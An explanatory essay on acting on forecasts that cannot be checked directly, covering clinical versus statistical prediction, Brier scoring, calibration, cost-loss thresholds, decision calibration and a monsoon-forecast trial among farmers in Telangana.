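# How decision-makers use model forecasts they cannot fully verify

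## What makes a forecast hard to verify, and how are forecasts scored?

A forecast is a stated probability or estimate of an outcome that its user does not yet know. Doctors, parole boards, admissions offices and governments act on forecasts from statistical models and, increasingly, from machine-learning models, which derive their rules from large collections of past cases. They usually have to act before anyone can tell whether the model was right about the case. Meteorologists, psychologists and earth scientists have each studied what stops people from checking a forecast and what a fair check would involve.

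A psychiatrist in an emergency department may have to decide whether to admit a man with severe depression. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) lists this decision among the questions that the psychologist Paul Meehl wanted to answer in the 1950s. Suppose a model estimates a 20% chance that the man will harm himself in the next three months if she sends him home. She can check that the records are his and were entered correctly, and she can ask how the model did on earlier patients, but she cannot check the 20% itself. If she sends him home and he stays safe, that outcome is consistent with a risk of 2%, 20% or 40%. If she admits him, she never learns what would have happened at home.

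### Five obstacles

Every forecast is hard to verify when the decision is made because the outcome comes later, but this delay alone is a minor obstacle. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reproduces a case from Meehl's book in which Henry Chauncey, later president of the Educational Testing Service, compared ways of predicting college grades at Harvard in 1936. Three members of the freshman dean's office and a formula each predicted the grades of 100 entering students. Nobody could check the predictions at the start of the year, but by the end of it Chauncey could compare all four sets with the real grades, and the formula came second. A weather service can check its forecast the next day, and can check hundreds of forecasts within a year.

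Other outcomes come too late or too rarely for anyone to build up a track record. The United States elects a president once every four years, and Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024) argue in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades* that such rare events offer little evidence of forecasting skill. Models of the proposed nuclear-waste repository at Yucca Mountain, Nevada, are even harder to verify. *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) points out that these models have to hold over periods so long that the site's geology will almost certainly change. Vague wording makes long-range forecasts more difficult to check. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* gives the example of a 1964 forecast that a central data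 store "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The forecast comes true in different decades depending on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of people.

Some outcomes can be observed only if the decision-maker chooses a particular option. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 offenders on parole in Illinois. Grove and Meehl knew of no earlier test of a formula against human judgement in forecasting behaviour (*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, 1996). Prisoners who are denied parole cannot break it, so Burgess had no outcomes for anyone the parole board had turned down. Medicine has the same gap when a biopsy settles the diagnosis but doctors order one only for patients who already look ill.

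A forecast can also change the event it is about. An analyst who had given Hillary Clinton a 98% chance of winning in 2016 later wrote, in an article for the Center for Politics, that overly certain forecasts might depress turnout, which could matter in a close race. Election forecasts also affect campaign strategy, according to *In Dice We Trust* (2024), a study of how to display them. If the favourite loses because enough supporters read the 98% figure and stayed at home, nobody can judge from the result whether the figure was sound when it was published. A psychiatrist who telephones her patient every morning because of the 20% forecast is deliberately trying to change the outcome she forecast.

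Someone who cannot wait for the outcome might check the reasoning behind a forecast, as an engineer checks a colleague's calculation. Many models do not allow this because nobody can follow their reasoning. Barot (2024), in *Predicting without explaining, or when algorithmic opacity muddies the waters*, notes that judging a numerical score would usually require redoing the inference behind it. A model's own explanation is not a safe substitute. Barot describes a test by Jin and colleagues (2024) in which a model worked through clinical cases with medical images. Its diagnoses were highly accurate, sometimes more so than those of physicians. But it often misread the image and gave faulty reasoning for a correct diagnosis, so a doctor who relied on the reasoning could have rejected the diagnosis.

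### Checking one forecast and checking a forecaster

One miss does not refute a forecast of 70%. If a forecaster's 70% forecasts are accurate, the events should fail to happen about three times in ten, and if they never fail, 70% was too low. A single miss is still some evidence against a forecast, and it is stronger evidence when the forecast was more confident. A miss is 50% likely if the true chance was 50% and 30% likely if it was 70%, a ratio of only five to three. Clinton's defeat was stronger evidence against the forecast that gave her a 98% chance of winning, because she was fifteen times as likely to lose if her true chance was 70% as she was if it was 98%. But nobody can determine the true chance from one election, and a single outcome can flatly contradict only a forecast of 0% or 100%.

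People can test the forecaster, meaning the person or model that issues many forecasts by the same method. Psychologists argued over whether a group's record can be applied to an individual case. In a 1942 passage that Recht quotes, Gordon Allport imagined that 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, and denied that any one of them therefore has an 80% chance of reoffending. He wrote that each boy is certain either to reoffend or not, and that anyone who knew all the causes in the boy's life could tell which. Meehl agreed that cases are unique. In 1952 the epidemiologist Bradford Hill replied to objections of this kind that uniqueness would be as much a problem for clinicians as for statisticians, since doctors also choose treatments by what happened to earlier patients.

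Hill's reply seems right as far as it goes, but it does not fully answer Allport. The 80% is the rate for a group, and the same boy belongs to many groups with different rates. The psychiatrist's 20% likewise describes a group of patients with similar inputs to the model. She may know something that places her patient in a different group, and the model's good record over thousands of patients does not show whether she does.

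Testing a forecaster also takes many forecasts. If a faultless forecaster gives each of 100 independent events a 70% chance, 61 to 79 of them will usually happen. If the forecaster gives the favorite a 70% chance in each of 25 presidential elections, a century's worth, 13 to 22 wins for the favorites would be unremarkable. Forecasters can add results from individual states, but forecasts for similar states tend to miss in the same direction, so fifty states provide much less evidence than fifty independent tests.

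### Calibration, resolution and the Brier score

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so that about 40% of the events to which a forecaster gives a 40% chance happen. Meteorologists often call this reliability. Resolution is how well a forecaster separates cases in which the event is likely from cases in which it is not. Zhu and Ebert explain in a note on forecast verification that the two are independent. An analyst with enough past cases can correct poor calibration by relabelling the forecasts. For example, if the event happens only 60% of the time after a forecast of 90%, the analyst can treat that forecast as 60%. Relabelling cannot add resolution, because that would require information the forecaster does not have.

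The usual measure that combines both comes from Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. It is the average, over all forecasts, of the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. The figures in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) are twice as large as today's because Brier added the squared gaps for rain and for no rain.

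In Brier's worked example, it rained on 3 of 10 occasions. A forecaster who says 30% every time scores 0.49 on each of the three wet occasions and 0.09 on each of the seven dry ones, an average of 0.21 on today's scale. These forecasts are perfectly calibrated but don't distinguish one occasion from another. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) makes the general point that reliable forecasts are not hard to produce if they don't have to be informative. The ten actual forecasts in Brier's example, which did distinguish between occasions, scored better, averaging just under 0.10.

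For example, suppose that 30 of 100 hospital patients will return within a month. One forecaster knows only that base rate. Two others can pick out a group of 40 patients of whom 24 will return, leaving 60 of whom 6 will return, but they express this knowledge differently.

| What the forecaster states | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% for all 100 patients | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
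| 60% for the group of 40, 10% for the group of 60 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| 100% for the group of 40, 0% for the group of 60 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.22 |

Calibration error is the average squared gap between each stated probability and how often the event then occurs. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's frequency and the overall 30%. The Brier score equals calibration error minus resolution, plus 0.21, which is the base rate multiplied by its complement (0.3 × 0.7). The forecaster who turns good information into flat yes-or-no statements scores slightly worse than the one who knows nothing about individual patients, but would score 0.15 by stating 60% and 10% instead.

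The third term measures how hard the cases are and, as Zhu and Ebert stress, does not depend on the quality of the forecasts. Because of this term, comparing raw scores across settings can be misleading. For an event that happens to one patient in a hundred, a constant forecast of 1% scores about 0.01, which looks excellent next to 0.15 but contains no information about any individual patient. A score can be interpreted only by comparing it with the score that forecasting the base rate would get on the same cases.

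Brier also described real forecasters whose forecasts had decent resolution but poor calibration. In a series of 85 rain forecasts, it rained about half the time when they had stated a probability of 80% or more, and 7% of the time when they had stated less than 20%. Rain was more likely when they gave high probabilities, but those probabilities were too high, and a user who knew this could have corrected for it.

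Brier wanted a score that would not encourage forecasters to misstate their beliefs, a long-standing complaint about earlier schemes, and his score achieves this. If a forecaster believes the chance is q and states p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is smallest, and therefore best, when p equals q. He acknowledged another old complaint, that the best-scoring forecasts may not be the most useful, and squared error does not resolve it. It weighs a gap in either direction equally, but for the psychiatrist a missed suicide attempt and an unneeded admission have very different consequences. Those consequences determine the action threshold, the probability above which admitting is the better choice.

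### From Meehl to Oreskes

Meehl's *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) gave the comparison of forecasters its modern form. He asked whether an expert weighing a set of facts about a person in his head predicts better than a formula or table that combines the same facts mechanically. In the extracts that Pollock gives, Meehl counted 16 to 20 studies, depending on how strict the criteria for inclusion were, and in all but one the formula did about as well as the clinician or better. The studies included Burgess's work on parole, which made predictions by counting how many of 21 factors were in a prisoner's favor. When this method predicted success it was right 76% of the time, against 85% and 80% for two prison psychiatrists, but when it predicted failure it was right 69% of the time, against 30% and 51%. Recht reports 86% and 51% for the method, so the exact margins are somewhat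 uncertain. The psychiatrists could also set aside doubtful cases, which the method could not.

Meehl was more careful than his reputation suggests. He noted that nearly all the studies predicted success in training, reoffending or recovery from psychosis, that little was known about how good the clinicians were, and that some formulas were tested on the same people whose data had set their weights, which gave them an advantage. Later work removed much of the doubt. Grove and Meehl report on 136 studies, of which 64 favoured the formula, 64 were roughly level and 8 favoured the clinician. Those eight had no obvious feature in common, although in most of them the clinician had extra information.

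Recht accepts this evidence but argues that the contest was nearly decided in advance. Meehl knew that a clinician may notice something a table leaves out, such as that a professor who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays has a broken leg this Friday. But he still insisted on counting how often such insights prove correct. Recht replies that once both sides agree to judge by averages, and the future resembles the past, the rule that did best on past averages wins almost by definition. The finding still matters, because a hospital with thousands of patients has good reason to care about averages. But it depends on the future resembling the past, which a decision-maker cannot confirm beforehand.

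Oreskes and colleagues argued in 1994 that models of natural systems, such as groundwater, rock chemistry and climate, cannot be verified in the strict sense of being shown to be true. They held that this is possible only in a closed system, where every component is known to be correct, and natural systems are open. They gave the example of a person who says "if it rains tomorrow, I will stay home" and then goes out in the rain because of a death in the family. The failed prediction did not show that the statement was false, because the statement was incomplete. A successful prediction does not show that a model is true either, because two different models can give the same output and two errors inside one model can cancel out. Agreement with observations therefore confirms a model in part, and more strongly when the observations are many and varied, but never establishes that it is true.

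Rykiel (1996), in *Testing ecological models*, found ecological modellers divided between those who considered validation essential and those who considered it impossible. The logical argument that it is impossible applies equally to weather models, which forecasters score every day, and to models of a waste site that nobody will ever score. For someone who has to act, that difference in track record matters more than the fact that neither kind of model can be validated in the strict sense.

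The more worrying evidence that Oreskes and colleagues cite in the 1994 paper is a review of five studies that compared groundwater models' predictions with what later happened. None of the models had predicted accurately, and models that fit past data well often did very badly later, because the modellers had misunderstood the system or because it had changed in ways they did not foresee. Oreskes and colleagues wanted modellers to stop using the word "verified" and to state how well a model performs compared with the observations, with other models of the same site and with what experience elsewhere suggests.

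## When is it worth acting on a forecast one cannot check?

A forecast that nobody can verify may still be good enough to act on. How good it has to be depends on the decision. Many decisions offer only two or three options, so a probability can be somewhat wrong without changing which option is best. Meteorologists worked this out for farmers, airlines and road crews, who must prepare for bad weather before they know whether it will come.

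### The cost-loss rule

Suppose someone can pay a cost C to protect against an event. If she does not pay and the event happens, she suffers a loss L that protection would have prevented.

| | Event happens | Event does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Protect | C | C |
| Do not protect | L | 0 |

If the probability of the event is p, protecting costs C for certain and not protecting costs pL on average. Protecting is therefore cheaper on average when pL > C, or equivalently when p > C/L, so C/L is the decision-maker's action threshold. In *Predictability and economic value*, Richardson traces this model to a 1922 paper by Ångström.

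Some people find it easier to compare the two possible mistakes. In *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, Gopalan and Hu (2025) give an example in which carrying an umbrella on a dry day has a penalty of 0.1 and being caught in the rain without one has a penalty of 0.9. The person's threshold is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9), or 10%. The cost-loss table leads to the same formula, since needless protection wastes C and failing to protect loses L − C more than protecting would have. On days when the chance of rain is exactly 10%, she will carry the umbrella needlessly nine times for each time she uses it, and on days with a higher chance the ratio is lower. A sensible person with a low threshold can therefore have many false alarms even when the forecasts are good.

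Low thresholds seem to be common. Richardson lists estimates of C/L from earlier studies: 3% for drying raisins, 2–5% for orchards, 1–12% for loading extra fuel on aircraft and 12.5% for gritting roads in winter. The ratio can also compare harms that are not financial. The psychiatrist with the 20% forecast might judge an episode of serious self-harm to be twenty times as bad as an admission. If admission were certain to prevent it, her threshold would be 5%. If admission would prevent only half of such episodes, the loss she could prevent would be halved and her threshold would double to 10%. The forecast is above both thresholds, so she does not need to decide which is right.

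### A forecast that is too high

Suppose a builder can cover fresh concrete for 20 a day and loses 100 if heavy rain falls on it uncovered. Her threshold for covering it is a 20% chance of heavy rain. The forecast gives a 40% chance on a fifth of days and 2.5% on the rest. If we assume for now that the forecast is calibrated, heavy rain falls on 10% of all days (0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 2.5%).

If she never covers the concrete, she loses 100 on the tenth of days when it rains, or 10 a day. If she always covers it, she spends 20 a day. If she follows the forecast, she spends 20 on the fifth of days when it predicts rain, or 4 a day. It also rains on 2.5% of the other days, when the concrete is uncovered, which adds 2 a day for a total of 6. With perfect foresight, she would spend 20 only on the wet days, or 2 a day.

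Now suppose that the forecaster is badly overconfident, and that rain falls on only 15% of the "40%" days.

| Average cost per day | Rain on 40% of "40%" days | Rain on 15% of "40%" days |
|---|---|---|
| Never protect | 10 | 5 |
| Always protect | 20 | 20 |
| Follow the forecast | 6 | 6 |
| Perfect foresight | 2 | 1 |

Following the forecast still costs 6, because she covers the concrete on those days whether or not it rains. But ignoring the forecast now costs only 5, so she would do better without it. She could not detect the problem from her spending, which is the same in both columns.

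If r is the true frequency of rain on the "40%" days, following the forecast saves 0.2 × (100r − 20) a day compared with ignoring it. The saving is 4 when r is 40%, 1 when r is 25%, and nothing when r is 20%. The builder therefore needs to know only that the true frequency on those days is above 20%, not that it is exactly 40%. On the "2.5%" days, she is right to leave the concrete uncovered as long as the true frequency is below 20%, although if it were 10% she would lose much more than she had budgeted for.

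She does not have to be sure that the frequency is above her threshold. The saving rises linearly with r, so only her average estimate of r matters. If she thinks the true frequency is equally likely to be 40% or 15%, her average estimate is 27.5%, and covering the concrete saves her 1.5 a day in expectation. This assumes that she cares only about her average costs. Richardson notes that the simple model makes this assumption, and that replacing money with utility, a measure of how much each outcome matters to the person, extends the model to risk-averse people. A builder who would go bankrupt after one soaked floor has good reason to protect the concrete at a probability well below 20%.

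### How much error a decision can absorb

The closer the stated probability is to the threshold, the more accurate it has to be. For the builder, whose threshold is 20%, the margins are as follows.

| Stated probability | Points by which it can be too high before protecting is a mistake | Average saving from protecting that day if the forecast is right | Average saving if the true frequency is 15 points lower |
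|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70 | 70 | 55 |
| 40% | 20 | 20 | 5 |
| 25% | 5 | 5 | −10 |
| 21% | 1 | 1 | −14 |

She can rely on almost any forecaster with some skill when the forecast is 90%, but a forecast of 21% is so close to her threshold that it must be accurate to within a point, which no record of ordinary length could establish. Small errors near the threshold cost her little, however. If the forecast is 21% and the true frequency is 19%, covering the concrete wastes only 1 on average. She should worry there about large errors, such as a forecast of 21% when the true frequency is 5%.

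According to Gopalan and Hu's general formula, acting on a wrong probability does harm only when the threshold lies between the stated probability and the true frequency. The harm is then proportional to the distance between the true frequency and the threshold. On the builder's "40%" days, the true frequency is 15%, which is 5 points from the threshold, so she wastes 5 on each of those days, or an average of 1 a day overall.

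The same miscalibration can therefore hurt one user and leave another unharmed. In an example from *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024), half of the forecasts are 40%, with a true frequency of 20%, and half are 60%, with a true frequency of 80%. Someone with a threshold of 50% makes the right choice every time. Someone with a threshold of 30% wrongly acts on the 40% forecasts, and someone with a threshold of 70% wrongly fails to act on the 60% forecasts.

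A user who knows roughly how miscalibrated a forecaster is can bound the average loss from trusting it. Gopalan and Hu prove that, for any decision whose payoffs run from 0 to 1, acting on the forecasts at face value loses, on average, at most twice the average gap between stated probability and true frequency. In the builder's case, the overconfident forecaster is off by 25 points on a fifth of days, which makes the average gap 5 points. With 100 at stake, the builder can therefore lose at most 10 a day on average, and her actual average loss is 1.

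Losses tend to be far below the ceiling when errors are small and the forecasts take many different values. Suppose the builder's forecasts are spread evenly from 5% to 100% and every one is 5 points too high. She makes the wrong decision only when the forecast is between 20% and 25%, which happens on about one day in nineteen, and she then wastes 2.5 on average. Her average loss is about 0.13 a day. If every forecast were 22% and the true frequency 17%, she would waste 3 every day. Her loss would be over twenty times as large with the same size of error, because all the forecasts would be just above her threshold.

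### When a forecast is worth having at all

A forecast can be accurate enough to act on and still be useless to a particular person. Suppose the forecast is always either 40% or 2.5%, and people take precautions when it exceeds their threshold. Someone with a 50% threshold would never take precautions, someone with a 1% threshold always would, and both would do the same without a forecast. Only people with thresholds between 2.5% and 40% gain from the forecast. *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships* (2025) proves more generally that calibrated forecasts need not be equally useful to everyone.

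Richardson measures a forecast's value as the share of the possible saving that it delivers. Calibrated forecasts cut the builder's costs from 10 to 6, and perfect foresight would cut them to 2, so the forecasts' value to her is one half. If covering the concrete cost 10 instead of 20, her threshold would equal the base rate of rain and the value would rise to two-thirds. According to an online guide to forecast verification from CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, value always peaks when the threshold equals the base rate. Always protecting and never protecting then cost the same on average, so new information helps most.

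Richardson also calculated the value of real forecasts, made five days ahead, of whether more than 1 mm of rain would fall in a day. They covered the northern hemisphere outside the tropics in the winter of 2001–02. A single yes-or-no forecast gave users with thresholds near 30% up to about 40% of the possible saving. It had no value for users with thresholds below 20% or above 60%. Probability forecasts from the same weather centre helped a much wider range of users, because each could apply their own threshold. A forecaster who issues only a yes or no in effect chooses one threshold for everyone, usually without knowing anyone's costs.

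The rule also assumes that people carry out the action it recommends. Roulston and Smith (2004) changed the model so that users comply less often with a forecaster's warnings after more false alarms. The best threshold for issuing a warning is then higher than C/L, at least when users are moderately intolerant of false alarms and confident forecasts are fairly common. This matters for someone who warns other people, but it gives the builder no reason to change her own threshold.

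### Why calibrated forecasts are safe on average

The builder went wrong because she took 40% at face value when the actual chance was 15%. Calibrated forecasts remove this danger. Gopalan and Hu prove that if forecasts are perfectly calibrated, no other rule for choosing actions from them does better on average than treating each forecast as correct, whatever the decision. A user who sees only the forecast cannot tell one "40%" day from another, so she has to treat them all alike. The event happens on 40% of those days, so the best action for the group is the one that would be best if the chance on each day were exactly 40%. Gopalan and Hu also prove that if taking forecasts at face value is the best policy for every possible decision, the forecasts must be calibrated.

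This is reassuring for someone who cannot check individual forecasts, since she can use them without knowing how they were made. But it doesn't mean that 40% is the true chance on any given day. Gopalan and Hu point out that one calibrated forecaster can give a day a 60% chance of rain while another gives it 30%, because they group days differently. A calibrated forecast can also be uninformative. If the builder heard only the base rate of 10% every day, she would never cover the concrete and would lose 10 a day, the same as without a forecast.

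Perfect calibration is also rare. A user who doubts a forecaster could ignore the forecasts and guard against the worst case. The builder would then cover the concrete every day at a cost of 20, which is more than three times the cost of following even the overconfident forecaster in the second column of the earlier table. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (2025) develops a compromise for partly calibrated forecasts, in which the decision-maker relies on whatever guarantee the forecaster can give and is cautious about the rest. This seems better than ignoring the forecast, but someone must still have established the partial guarantee.

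### Subgroups and multicalibration

The guarantee covers the average case among everyone who receives the same forecast, and it can fail for a subgroup that the user could have identified. Gopalan and Hu describe a model of disease risk that is calibrated for the population but miscalibrated for the small number of patients with a certain medical history. Suppose 100 patients receive a forecast of 40%, and 40 of them have the disease. Of the 80 patients without the history, 38 have the disease, and of the 20 with the history, only 2 do. A clinic with a treatment threshold of 20% would be right to treat the 80 and wrong to treat the 20, whose true rate is 10%. A specialist clinic with the same threshold that sees only patients with the history would be wrong every time it treated on a forecast of 40%, even though the model is calibrated for the population as a whole.

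Multicalibration, a stricter standard, addresses this problem. A forecaster is multicalibrated if its forecasts are calibrated both overall and within each of a specified set of groups, such as women over 60 or patients with a previous admission. The groups may overlap. The standard protects only the listed groups, and Gopalan and Hu note that data and computing power limit how many a forecaster can include. Allport's objection therefore still applies to a patient whose group nobody listed, but one can at least state which groups the forecaster covers.

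### Decision calibration

Calibration is difficult to achieve when there are many possible outcomes. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) considers a company that sells clinics a model for diagnosing skin diseases from images. The model gives each image a probability for every disease. It is fully calibrated if, among all images given the same set of probabilities, each disease occurs exactly as often as predicted. The number of possible sets grows so quickly with the number of diseases that the company could not collect enough cases to check them all.

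A common shortcut is to calibrate only the probability of the most likely disease. Zhao and colleagues show that this is enough for a user who either names a disease or answers "I don't know", provided every wrong diagnosis is equally bad. It is not enough for a clinic where missing a melanoma is much worse than missing a harmless mole.

Decision calibration requires only that forecasts be right in the ways that matter to a specified set of users. Each user can calculate from the forecasts alone the average loss to expect from a decision rule. If the forecaster is decision-calibrated for those users, this estimate matches the actual average loss, both for each user's own best rule and for the rules that would suit the others. So no user could do better on average by switching to another user's rule, and each knows their average loss in advance. Knowing the loss in advance is valuable when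 a hospital cannot follow up all of its patients and may never learn the actual losses from its decisions.

The builder's overconfident forecaster fails this standard. From its forecasts, she would calculate that never covering the concrete costs 10 a day, when it actually costs 5, and wrongly conclude that following the forecast saves money. A forecaster can, however, be badly miscalibrated and still pass. Suppose it splits the "40%" days into two equal groups, and forecasts 30% for the group where it rains on half the days and 50% for the group where it rains on 30% of them. Both forecasts are above the builder's 20% threshold, so she covers the concrete on all of these days, as she should, and her estimates of the average cost are correct. But someone with a threshold of 40% would protect on the wrong days and would do better to ignore the forecast.

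Zhao and colleagues also provide a method for adjusting an existing model so that it is decision-calibrated for every user who chooses among a limited number of actions. In tests on skin-lesion images and on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, the method led to better decisions than existing recalibration methods. They warn that the guarantee applies to average losses over a population, not to individual decisions. The guarantee also covers only users who decide on the forecast alone, not a doctor who combines it with her own observations.

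### Trusting a forecaster without copying it

Philosophers have also asked what it means for a user to treat an expert's opinions as better than her own. The traditional answer is that she should copy them, so if she learns that the expert's probability is 75%, she adopts 75% herself. In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) propose instead that deferring to an expert means preferring to make any decision with the expert's opinions rather than one's own. They compare this to giving the expert power of attorney, which the user must be willing to do before she knows what the expert will say.

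They prove that this preference is equivalent to a condition they call Total Trust. Under Total Trust, if the user learned only that the expert's estimate of a quantity was at least some number, her own estimate would be at least that number too, whatever the quantity and the number. The same holds for "at most". Total Trust is also equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be at least as accurate as one's own by any reasonable measure, including squared error, on which the Brier score is based.

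Dorst and colleagues were mainly concerned with experts who doubt their own expertise, because copying such an expert's confidence can be a mistake. In one of their examples, a doctor considers two diagnoses, A and B, equally likely. If A is correct, the specialist will be 90% confident of A, and if B is correct, she will be 80% confident of B. The doctor should trust her completely to make the decision, because she will favour the right diagnosis either way. But if he learns that she is 90% confident of A, he should become certain of A rather than copy her confidence, because she is 90% confident of A only when A is correct.

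An expert can also be overconfident and still deserve trust. For example, a user might expect a weather forecaster's record over 200 days to look like this.

| Forecast | Days | Days with rain |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 10 |
| 75% | 50 | 35 |
| 25% or 0% | 140 | 35 |

It rains on 80 of the 200 days, so without a forecast the user's estimate is 40%. When the forecast is exactly 75%, her best estimate is 35/50, or 70%, so she should not copy the forecast. When she learns only that the forecast is at least 75%, her estimate is 45/60, or 75%, which satisfies Total Trust.

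The hardest case is a user whose threshold lies between 70% and 75%. Suppose that protection costs her 72 and prevents a loss of 100. On her own she would never protect, and rain would cost her 8,000 over the 200 days. If she hands the decision to the forecaster, she protects on 60 days and loses 100 on each of the 35 remaining wet days, for a total cost of 7,820. Protecting on the "75%" days costs her a net 100, but protecting on the "100%" days saves 280, so handing over the decision is still worthwhile. If she instead heard the forecast and corrected it, she would protect only on the "100%" days, and her total cost would fall to 7,720. She can therefore trust the forecaster more than herself and still have something to add, for example by using a formula for pooling estimates.

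This example also connects Total Trust to the cost-loss rule. A user who would otherwise never protect gains by following a forecaster if, on days when the forecast is above her threshold, the event happens more often than that threshold. A user who would otherwise always protect gains if, on days when the forecast is below her threshold, the event happens less often than that threshold. Total Trust requires both conditions at every possible threshold, but the builder needs the condition to hold only at her own. Her overconfident forecaster fails it because rain falls on just 15% of the days with a forecast above 20%.

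The main weakness of this account is that Total Trust covers every possible decision, and hardly anyone trusts a real expert to that extent. Dorst and colleagues raise this problem themselves and accept that most real deference is limited to particular questions. For example, people rely on a weather forecaster about tomorrow's rain but not about whether to throw out last week's bananas. A model that predicts hospital readmission predicts nothing else, so the idea of letting it make any decision at all hardly applies.

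Dorst and colleagues sketch a local version in which the user trusts the expert only on a particular question and only for decisions whose payoffs depend on the answer. The weather example is of this kind. If an expert has no doubts about her own expertise, a user who trusts her on everything must copy her, but a user who trusts her on only one question need not. They conjectured that the local versions of Total Trust and of preferring the expert's decisions are equivalent, as the unlimited versions are, but had proved only one direction when they wrote. The missing proof does not affect a simple choice about whether to protect against a single event, because the user can do that calculation directly.

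In practice, few important decisions depend on the answer to one question. The psychiatrist might completely trust a model's forecast that her patient has a 20% chance of harming himself in the next three months. But whether to admit him also depends on whether he would lose his job, whether his sister can stay with him, and how much a hospital stay would reduce the risk. The forecast covers none of these, so she still has to decide what level of risk justifies admission.

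## Do people gain from weather forecasts they cannot check?

Weather forecasts are the most familiar case of people acting on the output of a model they cannot inspect. In YouGov's *Weather Forecasts* (2025), a poll of 1,100 American adults, 56% said they read, watched or listened to the local forecast at least once a day. How much they gain from it is hard to measure, because almost everyone in a rich country already has a forecast and researchers have no comparison group. The best evidence comes from Indian villages where few farmers had a useful forecast.

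### What stands in for checking

People who look at a forecast every day check it to some extent, since they can see whether it rains. They can spot a very bad forecaster this way, but not one whose probabilities are off by a few percentage points.

Weather services do the finer checking by comparing each day's forecasts with the weather that follows. The Met Office, Britain's national weather service, tests proposed upgrades alongside its existing system before they go live, according to its *Confidence gap presents a potential challenge for AI weather forecasts*. It has issued operational computer forecasts since November 1965. Outsiders can score forecasts too. *WP-MIP* (2026) describes a project, supported by the World Meteorological Organization, to collect forecasts from physics-based, machine-learning and hybrid models in one database that many research groups can evaluate. If a service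 kept its scores private, users would have to trust its scores as well as its forecasts.

Professional forecasters also stand between the models and the public. *National Weather Service (NWS) Forecasters' Perceptions of AI/ML and Its Use* (2024) found American forecasters willing to use whatever tools would improve their forecasts. According to McGovern (2025), they also worried that models trained on few extreme events might miss the next one, and that people might rely on a model in conditions unlike those in its training data. Daily scoring offers limited protection against these risks. Most days are ordinary, so a model can have an excellent average score and almost no record on severe storms.

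### A trial among farmers in Telangana

Farmers in the Indian state of Telangana have to choose crops and buy seed before they know when the monsoon will begin. Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2025), in *Beliefs, forecasts, and investments*, estimate that a three-week delay cuts rice yields by 2–3.4% and cotton yields by 5.2–8.6%. The only widely available long-range forecast predicted when the monsoon would reach Kerala, at India's southern tip, and that date has almost no correlation with the monsoon's arrival elsewhere. Most farmers relied on other farmers for weather information.

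In 2022 the researchers randomly assigned 250 villages to three groups. They offered farmers in 100 villages a forecast of when the monsoon would begin, farmers in 50 villages insurance against a late monsoon, and farmers in the other 100 neither. J-PAL's *The Impact of Long-Range Weather Forecasts for Farmers’ in India* reports 497 households in the forecast group, 248 in the insurance group and 495 in the group offered neither.

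The forecast came from a statistical method, developed at a climate institute in Potsdam, that uses climate data from the preceding months. The farmers could not check the method, so the researchers told them its track record. It had been within a week of the true date in 37 of the past 50 years, and correct in all of the last ten. Much of this record was a backcast, produced later by running the method on past years. The researchers also worked with ICRISAT, a crop-research organisation that local farmers know and trust. Over 85% of farmers took up the offer, although they were willing to pay little for the forecast.

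Before giving the forecast, the researchers asked each farmer to spread ten beans across the two-week periods of the local calendar to show when they expected the rains. The forecast was for an average year, with the monsoon starting between 11 and 19 June. That was bad news for farmers who had expected an early start and a long season, and good news for those who had expected a late start. In June, expectations in the forecast villages were 26% closer to the true date than in the comparison villages. The insurance offer contained no information about the weather and did not change expectations.

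The table compares farmers in the forecast villages with farmers in the comparison villages who had similar expectations.

| Effect of the forecast | Bad news (expected early rains) | No news (expected average rains) | Good news (expected late rains) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land cultivated | −22% | −3% | +21% |
| Spending on seed, labour and other inputs | −9% | −4% | +31% |
| Share growing a cash crop | +1.5 points | +4.5 points | +17 points |
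| Farm profit | −$401 | −$119 | −$65 |
| Farm profit, farmers without flood losses | −$341 | −$96 | +$498 |

The first three rows are the strongest evidence in the trial. Farmers who got good news responded differently from those who got bad news, by more than chance would plausibly explain, although the fall in spending after bad news is not clear on its own. Burlig and colleagues had planned to divide farmers into two groups but switched to three because about 40% had expected the rains within the forecast's range of dates. The change probably matters little, since an analysis that avoids grouping farmers gives similar results.

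The profit figures are much weaker, and none is clearly different from zero. Floods struck in July, and over half of the farmers reported losing crops. Among farmers who reported no crop losses, those who received good news harvested 57% more than similar farmers in comparison villages, but the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance.

Monthly food consumption rose by 7%, or 87 cents per person, across all farmers offered the forecast. An index of consumption, assets, livestock and savings rose by 0.06 standard deviations, slightly more than half the effect that another study found for a large irrigation scheme. Both results are only just statistically significant by the usual test, and the food result is no longer significant once the researchers correct for the number of outcomes they tested.

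The welfare index rose most, by 0.14 standard deviations, among farmers who got bad news, yet their farm profits seem to have fallen by about $400. Lower spending cannot explain this mismatch, because the profit figure already subtracts spending. Their profits from other businesses rose by only about $80. The estimates are imprecise enough that the mismatch could be noise, but it is a reason to trust the changes in planting more than the gain in welfare.

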